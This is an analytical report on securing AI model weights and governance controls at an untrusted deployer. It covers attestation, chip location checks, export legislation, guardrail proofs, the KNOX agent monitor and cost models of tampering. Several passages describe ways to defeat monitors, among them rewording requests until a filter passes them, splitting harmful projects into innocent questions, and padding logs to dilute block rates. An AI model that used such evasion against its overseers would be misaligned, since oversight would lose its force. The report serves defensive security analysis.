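| Intel's ownership endorsement | The data-centre company's inventory and signing key | A server leaves the building and keeps a valid endorsement |
| DCEA | The makers of the processor and TPM, and the company's physical security | An insider attacks the server where it stands |
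| Human witnesses | The witnesses | Someone moves or alters the server after the visit |
| Timed location check | The landmark, and the secrecy of the chip's key | Someone near the landmark answers with a stolen key |

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach acknowledge that a colluding data-centre company could remove an endorsed server and keep producing valid proofs until the endorsement expires or the company updates its inventory. An endorsement that lasted only a week would limit this to seven days, unless the company renewed it without checking that the server was still there. The checks give the developer reason to believe that the server is on a particular company's premises, but none of them prevents TEE.fail or DDRop. The protection then depends on how well that company controls its staff.

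### NVIDIA's location software and the Chip Security Act

Export controls have done the most to bring location checks into use. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require specialist GPU cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. The proof is for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls. NVIDIA introduced the tool in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The company will also continue its checks at customers' sites after delivery.

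Fleet Intelligence is free, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Martin expects NVIDIA's latest measures to matter most to its partners that do business in places such as Malaysia and Singapore. Customers run the software themselves, so its value against a dishonest customer depends on how hard the reports are to falsify. The site visits provide an independent check. In the running example, Fleet Intelligence might show the developer that the GPUs had not left the deployer's building, but it would not detect an interposer on the central processor's memory.

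The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some check of this kind for exported AI chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows inspections, written assurances from companies, or signals from the chip itself. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that NVIDIA representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but NVIDIA did not confirm this.

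Under the version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would choose the method and have up to a year to impose it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that this version calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or unannounced. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. An owner who knows the date can move smuggled chips back beforehand or hide altered ones, and the formula for random samples no longer applies.

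The Chip Security Act has since moved close to passage as part of the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supported the chip measures. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the defence bill's text on 8 December, that it included three chip measures, and that the House could vote within days. The Chip Security Act is one of the three, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Neither chamber had held its final vote at that point.

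## When the deployer itself is the adversary

When a deployer is fully compromised, the attacker controls its software, firmware, staff, premises and records, and so does not have to avoid the deployer's guards as a dishonest technician would. The attacker does not control the chip maker's signing keys, the developer's premises or the inside of any chip it has not yet broken. The deployer may have planned a theft from the start, or a government or criminal group may have taken it over. The developer would see the same servers and receive the same reports in either case.

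Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly assume that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE and that any party may attack the others. Practical designs often assume a weaker attacker. *C8s* treats the company that runs the host software as untrusted, but assumes that whoever installs and cables the machine will not probe its memory wires, swap its memory modules or use its debugging ports. In a public cloud, both are usually the same company. The distinction is useful against an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password but cannot enter the building. It does not help against a fully compromised deployer, whose administrators and technicians work for the same attacker.

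### Why the deployer's own safeguards stop counting

Suppose guards, cameras and a rule that two people must be present each independently stop 90 percent of thieves. An outside thief then gets past all three once in 1,000 attempts. If the deployer is the thief, its guards open the door, its staff delete the recording and the second person helps. The thief succeeds every time, so a risk assessment that multiplied the three failure rates would understate the risk by a factor of 1,000.

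If the deployer's staff write and store the logs, the deployer can falsify them. The log of the developer's key service is still useful as evidence because the deployer cannot edit it, but it covers only key releases. A seal is evidence only if the developer's own inspector examines it. For any safeguard, the developer can ask whether it would still work if the deployer wanted it to fail.

### What survives for each goal

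The table below applies this test to the running example. With perfect hardware, no chip leaks a key or signs a false statement. With one broken device, the deployer can read and alter everything on one of its 1,000 servers and sign with that server's key. With a deceived verifier, the developer's key service accepts false evidence from any server, even though the chips are sound.

| Goal | Perfect hardware | One broken device | Deceived verifier |
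|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of weights | The file stays unreadable, but the deployer can train another model on the answers | Lost, because one readable copy is enough | Lost, because the deployer's own program receives the key |
| Integrity of the safety filter | The approved filter runs unaltered, but may miss harmful requests | Lost, because the deployer can run the copied weights without the filter | Lost, because the deployer can start an image with no filter |
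| Compute metering | Counts are correct for every chip with a meter, but say nothing about other chips | Wrong for one server in 1,000 | Reports are worthless, but a chip with its own limit still stops when its licence runs out |
| Location | Each chip is within a known distance of a landmark, but its remote users may be anywhere | Unknown for one server | Unknown for all, unless somebody visits |
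| Limit on copies | Each running copy needs a key release, so the developer can count them | Lost, because the deployer can copy the readable file | Lost for the same reason |

Secrecy, the filter and the limit on copies all fail as soon as the deployer has a readable copy of the model. Metering and location checks fail more gradually. If the deployer breaks one server, it can hide only about 0.1 percent of its computation.

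This difference limits a standard Ansari proposes for governance hardware. Ansari argues that protection need not be perfect if evasion costs companies and criminal groups more than compliance, and if attacks by states leave evidence that inspectors can find. The standard seems adequate for metering and location but not for secrecy, since finding evidence of a theft does not make the weights secret again.

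### What perfect hardware leaves open

The deployer can start the developer's loader, pass every check and then use the authorised model for a forbidden purpose, such as helping to write malware. The attestation would be the same for a hospital summarising patient records, because the measurement covers the software, not the requests.

A hostile deployer can train another model on the original model's answers, a method called distillation. Suppose it runs 1,000 servers, each writing 5,000 words a second for all its users together. The servers then write 432 billion words a day, and 1 percent of that would give the deployer more than 4 billion words of training text daily. A limit on outgoing data would not prevent this, since the deployer can train the second model in the same building. The copy may be worse than the original, but the developer has no control over it.

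*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists TEEs, watermarks and model fingerprints as safeguards against extraction and distillation. TEEs protect against someone reading the weights from memory, but not against distillation, which needs only the model's outputs. A watermark hidden as a pattern in the model's text might later help show where a second model's training data came from, but it would not prevent the training.

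A deployer can combine permitted operations into a forbidden one. It might divide a harmful project into 50 innocent-looking questions and assemble the answers outside the TEE, where no filter can inspect the whole. A deployer can also split up a training run. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could be disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. If the reporting threshold were above 10²² operations, none of the jobs would reach it.

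Withholding records is harder to prevent than altering them. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's system in which the operator publishes an encrypted copy of every request and answer with a signed receipt. If somebody disputes an answer, a group of verifiers decrypts the record inside TEEs and repeats the calculation. The software is designed to give exactly the same output on the same type of GPU, so any difference exposes a false answer. But the verifiers cannot repeat a request that the operator never published. A customer who sent the request could complain, whereas a deployer that misuses the model is its own customer, so nobody outside would know that a record was missing.

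The deployer can also switch the machine off. This usually does the developer little harm, since a stopped model leaks nothing more. It matters if other people depend on the service, or if losing power destroys a record before anyone outside has received it.

### Proof that a filter ran

Attestation can at least show that a particular safety filter, or guardrail, was in place. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests this for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. The concern is that a company might advertise a guardrail but not run it. In the running example, the suspected company would be the deployer.

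One system puts an open-source filter into a wrapper program that controls everything the agent receives and sends. The trusted execution environment (TEE) measures the wrapper before the deployer loads its private agent. For each response, the TEE signs the measurement together with a hash of the request and response. A user can then check the measurement against one computed from the public source code, and the hash against the conversation, without the deployer having to reveal how its agent works.

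Jin and colleagues built the system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and simulated three kinds of tampering. The checks caught a changed line of filter code in all 10 trials, a changed byte in the attestation in all 100, and a changed response in all 100. Filtering and writing the response each took 25 to 38 percent longer than without a TEE. Signing added about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, over 18 times as much as a small ordinary one, mainly because the protected program needed more memory.

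The filters themselves performed much worse. Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, found only 54 percent of the unsafe examples in a public collection of chatbot conversations. Of the examples it flagged, 59 percent were unsafe. A fact-checking filter called Loki caught 81 percent of false statements but also rejected 39 percent of true ones. All these mistakes would still come with a valid proof, because the filter did run.

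A deployer can try to get past the filter by rewording a harmful request repeatedly. If five rewordings each had an independent 46 percent chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 95 percent of the time. Real rewordings are not independent, but the deployer can try thousands of them. It can also practise on its own copy of the filter, since the user's check requires public source code. Jin and colleagues warn of this and say that their system should not be advertised as proof of safety.

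The proof also depends on what the measured program includes. In the experiments, the wrapper sent text to Llama Guard through an outside service, so the attestation covered the call to the filter but not the computer that ran the filter. The agent is not measured either. If it could execute commands inside the TEE, it might bypass the wrapper, so Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of written instructions.

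### Facts and judgements of harm

Even with a better filter, somebody would still have to decide what counts as a mistake. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) separate facts that hardware can attest from judgements that it cannot. They propose that the people affected by an AI agent decide together whether it may run, and that a signed licence then give it a limited amount of computation.

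Hardware can attest which model ran, how much computation it used, whether it stayed inside its sandbox and whether it called only permitted tools, but not whether the result was harmless. If an attestation shows that an agent sent 40 emails with an approved tool, somebody still has to read them and probably ask the recipients to find out whether they were fraudulent. Chandra and colleagues assign the decision about harm to an audit or a court-like process, with time for challenges and an appeal.

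They think the process works best where the outcome is easy to check, such as whether a power grid stayed up or a fund lost money. It works badly where harm is spread thinly, appears late or is disputed. They exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm, and rely there on a safety limit that the participants cannot raise. The models a developer most wants to protect may well fall under this exclusion, because a finding of harm would come too late.

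### KNOX: attesting more of the run

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, try to extend attestation from which software is loaded to what an agent does. Their system is for regulators who want to test a company's AI without seeing its weights. It runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

For each prompt, a planning model writes a list of expected tool calls, such as "read the reviews" and then "send this email". KNOX turns the list into a policy and attests it. A second model carries out the task, and a monitor checks every action against the policy before allowing it. KNOX records each action and decision in a chain of hashes, where each value depends on the one before, so nobody can remove or reorder an entry unnoticed. A single hardware attestation covers the finished record.

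Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with simulated tools that returned placeholder answers. Some tests included prompt injection, in which text the agent reads, such as a web page, contains instructions to do something else.

| Check | How it decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planned tool calls | Exact comparison of hashes | Blocked every deviation and no permitted call |
| Requests to the operating system | List of permitted requests | Blocked 74 percent of violations with the monitor alone, and all of them with added operating-system restrictions |
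| Stop conditions | Time limits, resource limits and stop signals | Stopped every run it should have, and no others |
| Privacy law | A language model acts as judge | Blocked 82 to 100 percent of violations and allowed 90 to 96 percent of lawful actions, depending on the agent's model |

KNOX added less than 1 percent to the running time, excluding the overhead of the TEE itself. The exact checks work very well, but the check that requires judgement gives weaker results. Regulators can identify the judge by its hash and test it on their own examples, but they cannot prove that its future judgements will be correct.

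These results do not carry over to a fully compromised deployer. Duddu and colleagues assume that the user's prompt is honest and that the attacker can change only the outside material the agent reads. But a deployer writes its own prompts. If it asks for something forbidden, the planner may include the forbidden step in the policy, and the monitor will then find that the action matches the policy. Only the judge could still catch this, and in the experiments it covered just two privacy laws.

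The deployer can stop a run that would embarrass it. If the host kills the process, KNOX loses everything it held in memory, including unfinished attestations. A regulator who receives part of a record can check that part, but otherwise learns only that the run didn't finish. The developer could respond by refusing to issue further credentials until every run it knows of has a complete record, but accidental crashes would then interrupt the service.

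Duddu and colleagues suggest that regulators could approve an agent if the share of blocked actions stays below a threshold. A deployer could lower this share by adding harmless actions. For example, if the monitor blocks 100 of 10,000 actions, adding 90,000 harmless ones reduces the share from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. To prevent this, regulators would have to choose the test prompts themselves.

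Physical attacks are outside KNOX's threat model. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge the recent attacks on DDR5 memory and say that KNOX's guarantees would apply once chip makers have defences against those attacks.

### How the developer can respond

Since attestation leaves these gaps, the developer has to change what it gives the deployer, or what the deployer stands to lose.

| Response | Goals it helps to protect | Cost to the deployer |
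|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights on the developer's premises | Secrecy, filter, copies, and metering of this model | Depends on a network connection and sends its data outside |
| Issue short-lived credentials | Metering and copies; also limits how long known misuse can last | Service stops if renewals stop |
| Split key custody | Secrecy, filter and copies, if one key holder is dishonest or deceived | More organisations can delay or refuse an unlock |
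| Ship fewer capabilities | None directly, but limits the harm if other protections fail | Loses capabilities it may need |
| Inspect from outside | Metering and location | Interruptions and loss of confidentiality |
| Attach legal liability | All five, if somebody can prove a breach | Money tied up in a bond or insurance, and the risk of lawsuits |

Keeping the weights on the developer's premises is the strongest protection for their secrecy, because the deployer never holds the file and only sends requests. The developer can also notice an unusual volume of requests and slow them down, which makes distillation harder. This arrangement does not protect the model's trained refusals if customers are allowed to train the model further. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, were enough to undermine a model's safety training.

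A site without an outside connection cannot use a remote model, and even a connected site gives up some independence. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a paper on distributed AI systems, lists remote authentication, software updates and outside custody of encryption keys among the dependencies that reduce an operator's autonomy, even when the hardware is local. Gomes adds that restrictions may push users towards channels with less oversight, and points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million of NVIDIA chips. The case shows that some buyers evade export controls, but it is weaker evidence about a deployer that can still use the model remotely.

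**Short-lived credentials.** If the loader must renew its permission every 24 hours and erases the weights when it can't, a deployer can keep running the model for at most a day after the developer cuts it off. Hourly renewal reduces this to an hour, but an honest deployer's service then also fails if the developer's system is down for more than an hour. Chandra and colleagues would use an offline chip licence that also names the permitted model. Expiry, like revocation, does not affect weights the deployer has already copied.

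Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service for especially risky models offline and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. This seems to conflict with hourly renewals, but the developer could run a separate renewal service that is always online and does not hold the decryption key.

If the developer splits the decryption key between two verifiers, no server can start while either is down. If the key is instead divided among three organisations so that any two can reconstruct it, servers can still start when one is down. Suppose the key is 7. The developer picks a random slope, 4, and calculates 7 + 4x for x = 1, 2 and 3, keeping the remainder after division by 11. The three shares are 0, 4 and 8. One share reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could have any value at x = 0. Two shares determine the line. From 0 at x = 1 and 8 at x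 = 3, the loader finds the slope 4, goes back one step to x = 0 and gets −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

Alves and colleagues use such a scheme to protect the key to their stored requests and answers. Each holder releases its share only to a TEE that passes attestation. In the running example, this would stop a corrupt administrator at one organisation from unlocking the weights alone, but not a deployer with a compromised chip. All the holders would see the same convincing attestation, and the whole key would then be reassembled in memory that the deployer can read.

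If each of five key-share holders is reachable 99 percent of the time, independently, an unlock that requires all five will fail about 5 percent of the time. Requiring any three reduces the failure rate to about 0.001 percent, but three dishonest holders can then release the key. Split custody can also benefit the deployer, since the developer can no longer cut off the deployer's access alone if the other holders have enough shares to release the key.

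Ansari classifies as speculative a related proposal to require several parties to approve a large training run. Nobody has built a prototype, and its supporters have not settled who should sign or what happens if a signatory does not respond. Chandra and colleagues also treat custody of the licence-signing key as a central assumption, because whoever holds the key decides what may run.

The developer can leave dangerous abilities out of the model it ships, so the deployer cannot steal them. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, try to include such abilities but lock them with a secret key that specifies how to rearrange about 5 percent of the weights. Without the key, the model works normally but lacks the extra abilities.

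The experiments used models with 180 million and 650 million weights. The smaller model recalled 400 invented biographies perfectly with the key and none without it. An attacker who trained the unlocked part on half of the biographies recovered none of the others, and having 90 percent of the key was almost useless. The less compute-intensive version of the method added about 5 percent to the computation for the initial training.

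The biographies are a favourable test, because knowing one invented person's salary does not help anyone guess another's. El Feghali and colleagues also locked away a model's knowledge of Spanish, but skills like this are different because a deployer with Spanish text could teach the model Spanish again. They acknowledge that they have no security proof and that much larger models may leak in new ways. A deployer authorised to use the locked abilities would also need the key on its servers, where one compromised device could reveal it.

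Outside inspectors can find missing or altered servers through visits and location checks, and can detect undeclared ones by measuring electricity or heat. The measuring instruments must belong to someone other than the deployer, such as the electricity company. Small projects are hard to detect. Ansari reports that BLOOM's training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. If the deployer's 1,000 servers draw 10 kilowatts each, a job of that size adds only 1.5 percent to the total.

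Software that classifies workloads from power use, network traffic and processor activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. It also relies on readings from inside the data centre, which a fully compromised deployer could falsify.

**Legal liability.** Courts can punish misuse that chips cannot detect, but only after somebody has discovered and proved it. If the weights are worth $100 million to a deployer that expects a 5 percent chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion for the theft to lose money on average. A company without that much money has less to fear, and a state agency may not fear foreign courts at all. Gomes also notes that liability does not address non-commercial misuse.

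Chandra and colleagues propose that the deployer post a bond in advance, which it forfeits to the people harmed if the review process confirms the harm. In return, its liability is capped at the bond as long as attestation shows that it stayed within its licence. Its liability outside the licence is unlimited. The cap gives an honest company a reason to accept the controls, but applying it to theft would be dangerous, because a deployer that had extracted an attestation key could take the weights and then present forged evidence that it had complied.

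## How the remaining risk is measured

None of these responses removes the risk, so the developer has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before it ships the weights. The assessment starts by describing the asset, the adversary, the access and the safeguards. The asset is the secrecy of the weights, which is lost if a single readable copy gets out. Almost every figure below would change if the asset were instead an accurate count of computation. The adversary could be an outside thief, a technician or the deployer itself. Access is whatever that adversary already controls, such as administrator rights or an hour alone with a server. A safeguard counts only if it would work against that adversary.

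The developer then estimates what an attack would cost, how far one success would reach, and how likely somebody is to notice. It compares the attacker's cost with the gain, because a thief picks the weakest server and attacks only if the gain seems worth it. Engineers often estimate other risks from past frequency. If 2 percent of disks fail each year, for example, a deployer with 1,000 disks can expect to replace about 20. A count of past thefts would not account for the thief's choices, and it would miss thefts that nobody discovered.

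Finally, somebody has to accept the remaining risk. The developer's board can accept the risk to the company's own revenue. But if a stolen model could help someone build a weapon, most of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the decision, so a regulator or legislature has a better claim to make it.

### Scoring an attack under Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying security products. An independent laboratory tries to break the product, and a public body decides whether to issue a certificate. For chips that must withstand an attacker who has physical possession of them, the European Union's scheme uses *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA lists the final text, dated 16 December 2025, as the applicable version.

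The laboratory gives an attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, number of devices and equipment it takes. It scores finding the attack and repeating it on another device from written instructions separately, then adds the two scores. A high total is good for the product because it means the attack is hard. A total of up to 15 earns the product no rating, 16 to 20 is "basic", 21 to 24 "enhanced-basic", 25 to 30 "moderate", and 31 or more "high".

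EUCLEAK, Roche's attack on Infineon's secure elements, is a good example because chips of this kind go through these evaluations. The points below are estimates based on the published description, not a laboratory's rating.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 4 | More than a month to develop, then just over a day per key |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | An expert to devise it, a proficient person to follow instructions |
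| Knowledge of the chip | 0 | 0 | Public information only |
| Number of devices | 0 | 0 | Fewer than ten |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | A station for measuring electromagnetic signals |
| Practice samples | 2 | – | A similar smart card that accepts chosen keys |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 25 altogether |

The practice card adds two points even though anyone could buy one, because it was not publicly known that the card could stand in for the real target. The total of 25 puts the chip in the "moderate" band. The highest Common Criteria level for resistance to attack requires "high", so a chip with this flaw would not meet that level.

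Small changes in judgement can change the result. Roche expects that more engineering would cut the day of analysis to less than an hour. That would take one point off the score for the time needed to repeat the attack, and the chip would drop to "enhanced-basic". The equipment score is also debatable. ENISA classes equipment mainly by price and counts anything up to €10,000 as "standard". Roche's cheaper set-up cost about that much, but ENISA's list of examples puts electromagnetic measuring stations in the more expensive "specialized" class. Scoring by price would take off another four points.

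A bigger weakness is that the total combines effort that only the first attacker has to make with effort that every attacker has to make. Now that Roche has published his method, the next attacker faces something closer to the ten points in the second column. The scheme partly allows for this, because certification bodies set a date after which the effort of inventing an attack no longer counts. That could remove up to ten points here and leave the chip with no rating at all, even though the chip itself would not have changed.

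The score also barely reflects what the attacker gains. If finding the attack reveals a master key common to all devices, repeating the attack adds no points, since the instructions can include the key. This lowers the total, but a shared key can still score well if the first extraction is hard enough. An extraction that takes more than a month, experts in several fields, closely guarded design information and several kinds of very expensive equipment would score 5 + 7 + 6 + 7 = 25 points. EUCLEAK has the same score, although it yields the keys of only one device at a time, while the master key opens every device.

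ENISA considers reach when deciding whether an attack is too slow to be useful. An attack that takes a week is impractical if the card holds only its own key and the issuer blocks that key within days of a reported loss, but even a year-long attack may be worthwhile if the card holds a key for the whole system. Each server in the running example has its own attestation key, but the servers resemble the second kind of card because any of those keys can unlock the same weights.

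Evaluators also have limited time. The guidance suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip. The SL5 standard assumes an adversary with 1,000 experts, who could spend 24,000 person-months in two years. Laboratories may estimate what a longer attack would achieve only where their measurements support the estimate, so they can't do this for an attack nobody on the team has thought of.

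### FIPS 140-3 levels

FIPS 140-3 is the current version of the US standard for cryptographic modules, the devices or programs that store keys and calculate with them. For hardware, Level 1 requires approved algorithms and production-quality parts. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering. Level 3 also requires the module to erase its secrets when somebody opens a cover. Level 4 adds that it must detect intrusion from any direction and protect itself against abnormal voltage and temperature. Thiergart and colleagues require at least Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings.

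The levels are useful for choosing a product, but they describe its features rather than the resources an attack would require. They also apply only inside the module's boundary. For example, a developer might keep the weights' decryption key in a Level 4 module. If the deployer presents a forged attestation that the key service accepts, the module will release the key as designed, and the deployer will get the weights even though the module's certificate remains valid.

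### RAND's attacker categories and Ansari's tiers

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five categories of attacker by the people, time, money and access behind a single operation. An amateur has a few days and up to $1,000, and a lone professional has several weeks and up to $10,000. Criminal groups and insiders form the middle category, with up to $1 million. A leading state's ordinary operations have up to $10 million, and its top-priority operations have up to $1 billion. The report's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these categories. The report also identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

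This is a better starting point for the developer than a product certificate, because it covers networks, staff and buildings as well as chips. But the categories are based on the assumption that money, skill and access tend to grow together, which doesn't hold for a compromised deployer. A small company with a grudge might have an amateur's budget but better access to its own servers than most intelligence services could get. The equipment for TEE.fail costs less than $1,000, so the attack would belong in the lowest category if judged by price alone. A developer that classified its deployer by budget would choose a security level that is far too low.

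The developer also has to choose which attacker to plan for, because the scale does not determine this. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extends the approach to research know-how, calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". The framework describes the protection needed against a given attacker, and the organisation has to choose the attacker.

Ansari uses three tiers, based mainly on the methods an attacker could realistically use:

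| Tier | Likely methods | Standard Ansari proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial companies | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in licence checks | Evasion costs more than compliance |
| Well-resourced groups in permissive countries | Power and electromagnetic measurements, voltage glitches | Evasion costs more than compliance |
| States | Editing circuits, probing chips, planting backdoors during manufacture | Attacks leave evidence that inspectors can find |

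Ansari argues that even a state could not afford to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one, and that a backdoor planted in a whole production run is the more serious threat. This argument is convincing for export controls, but not for keeping the weights secret.

The difference between companies and better-resourced groups has also become less clear. Ansari expects companies to attack mostly through software, which was reasonable while physical attacks needed a laboratory. But the parts for DDRop, a physical attack published five months after Ansari's paper, cost $159, which even a company that would never buy a focused ion beam could easily afford.

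### A cost model for a fleet

A simple model with invented figures shows how cost, reach and detection interact. Suppose a deployer wants to evade a computing licence and must tamper with each server separately. Each altered server earns it V = $10,000. Developing the attack costs F = $200,000 once, and applying it costs c = $2,000 per server. Each altered server has an independent chance p = 0.02 of exposing the scheme, which is roughly the chance that a perfect inspector would find it by opening 20 out of 1,000 servers. If anyone discovers the scheme, the deployer pays a single penalty of L = $10 million.

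The chance that all n altered servers escape notice is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the deployer's expected profit is

nV − F − nc − L(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

| Servers altered | Profit before any penalty | Chance of discovery | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$192,000 | 2% | −$392,000 |
| 10 | −$120,000 | 18% | −$1.9 million |
| 160 | $1.1 million | 96% | −$8.5 million |
| 1,000 | $7.8 million | Almost 100% | −$2.2 million |

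On these figures, the deployer would lose money by tampering with its servers. The loss is greatest at about 160 servers and then shrinks, because discovery is already almost certain and the penalty does not grow. Above 1,275 servers, tampering would be profitable even though the deployer could expect to be caught. A fixed fine that deters this deployer would therefore not deter one with 2,000 servers, so a regulator would do better to set the penalty per server.

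Now suppose that the deployer extracts one key from one server and the key works for the whole fleet. It still gains $10 million, but it tampers with only one machine and runs a 2 percent risk of the penalty. The expected profit is

$10,000,000 − $200,000 − $2,000 − $200,000 = $9,598,000

or about $9.6 million. The change in reach alone is worth $11.8 million to the deployer. The next table changes other assumptions one at a time, with all 1,000 servers altered separately.

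| Changed assumption | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| None | −$2.2 million |
| The cost per server falls from $2,000 to $159 | −$0.4 million |
| The chance of discovery per server halves to 1% | −$2.2 million |
| The chance of discovery per server falls to 0.1% | $1.5 million |
| Each server earns $12,500 instead of $10,000 | $0.3 million |
| There is a 30% chance that inspectors cannot recognise this kind of tampering at all | $0.8 million |
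| The attacker does not fear the penalty | $7.8 million |

The cost of equipment matters little here. Even if tampering cost nothing per server, the deployer would still lose $200,000. Halving the chance of discovery on each server makes no visible difference either, because inspectors have so many chances to find tampering across 1,000 servers.

The formula assumes that each altered server gives inspectors an independent chance of discovery. This assumption is more doubtful, because inspectors who don't know what an interposer looks like will miss all 1,000. If the chance of such a shared failure is more than 22 percent, tampering is worthwhile.

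For the theft of weights, the developer has to change the formula itself. The deployer gains the value of the model, W, only once, however many servers it attacks, so its expected profit from attacking one server is

W − F − c − pL = W − $402,000

Any model worth more than $402,000 to the deployer is then worth stealing. Both formulas assume that the attacker keeps the whole gain after discovery. This is right for stolen weights but overstates the gain from licence evasion, because an inspector can shut down the altered servers.

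### How estimates age

A 2020 estimate put the cost of equipment to attack a memory bus at about $170,000. TEE.fail brought this below $1,000 in 2025, and DDRop's parts cost $159 in 2026. If the cost had fallen smoothly, it would have halved about every seven months.

A curve through the three published costs would be misleading, because the three devices do different jobs. Chuang and colleagues also say that the older figure of $170,000 was "vastly overestimated", so part of the fall corrects a mistake rather than reflecting cheaper technology. That correction is not reassuring, because anyone who relied on the figure in 2020 was probably already wrong. A published cost is best read as an upper limit, since nobody is obliged to publish a cheaper method.

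Large drops in equipment prices change attack scores only slightly. Under ENISA's price bands, equipment scores seven points in total at $170,000 and three at either $1,000 or $159.

Security certificates are useful evidence, but they also weaken as attack methods improve. About 80 evaluations missed Infineon's flaw. Roche recalls that in 2021 his laboratory, NinjaLab, found a side channel in an older family of NXP chips, one of which Google used in its Titan security key. That attack took about ten hours with the device and six hours of analysis. The German technology site heise online reported that, after EUCLEAK, products certified by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security were found to have the flaw and needed new certificates with updated software. The earlier certificates had recorded that a competent laboratory found no practical attack in the time it had.

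The developer can allow for unknown attacks in its estimate. If each year brings a 20 percent chance (another invented figure) of a practical new attack on the deployer's hardware, the chance of at least one over a five-year service life is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. Recent experience with server TEEs has been worse. Between December 2024 and November 2026, researchers published more than half a dozen attacks that could read protected data or forge attestations. Only some had fixes, and a risk assessment from early 2024 would have included none of these attacks.

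### A proof that assumes the platform holds

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) offers a formal proof instead of estimates like these. It proposes a safety system for AI that controls cars and other critical machines, and the proof is meant to show that the AI cannot break the system, even with unlimited intelligence and the worst possible intentions. The AI may send commands only through a small rule-checking program on a separate controller. The controller contains a TPM and loads the program and its rules only if they carry valid signatures.

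Wang and colleagues list nine ways to attack the system and conclude that all are blocked. Several of the attacks depend on one another. An attacker cannot replace the rule checker while the trusted platform works, and cannot forge rules without corrupting the checker or the signing software, or stealing a signing key. Much of the list therefore depends on the trusted platform failing or a key leaking. Wang and colleagues treat both as blocked under an assumption they call H2, which limits the AI to software and network attacks and excludes physical attacks on hardware.

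In simplified form, the proof runs as follows:

1. The platform loads a program only if its signature is valid.
2. Only the authorised signer can produce a valid signature.
3. Therefore the program that runs is the approved rule checker.
4. The approved rules turn every command into an acceptable one.
5. Therefore every command that reaches the machine is acceptable.

Steps 3 and 5 follow from the others, but steps 1, 2 and 4 are assumptions. A voltage glitch that makes the platform skip the signature check would break step 1, and an extracted key would break step 2. In either case, the logic would still be correct, but its conclusion would no longer apply. One line of the published proof cites "P6", the label for a compromise of the trusted platform, as a premise. Presumably the intended premise is that such a compromise is impossible, which a sceptic would want proved.

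H2 is open to question even for software attacks. Wang and colleagues include software attacks that target hardware, but they assert without demonstrating that the platform can protect itself against them. Researchers have found timing leaks in two makers' TPMs that software alone can measure. The experiments tested whether the rule checker corrected a language model's moves on small maps, whether the controller rejected altered files, and whether it blocked other programs from the machine's controls. They do not settle the question, because none of them attacked the TPM or the keys.

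Wang and colleagues state their assumptions openly, and excluding physical attacks is fairly reasonable when the adversary is an AI with no physical access to the controller. Applying the word "provable" to a different adversary is a problem. In the running example, the deployer owns the hardware, so H2 is false. More generally, if the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an attacker can break the platform, a proof that assumes a sound platform cannot justify more than 90 percent confidence in the result. The remaining 10 percent belongs in the risk assessment, where somebody has to accept it.

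### Which standard to demand

The people who work on this hardware disagree about how much resistance to tampering is enough. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect the diversion of nuclear material rather than make it impossible. For AI chips, the evidence could come from inspections, cutting open a sample of chips, or gaps in ownership records. This approach suits licences and location checks, where there is still time to respond after a violation is detected, but it does not suit keeping information secret.

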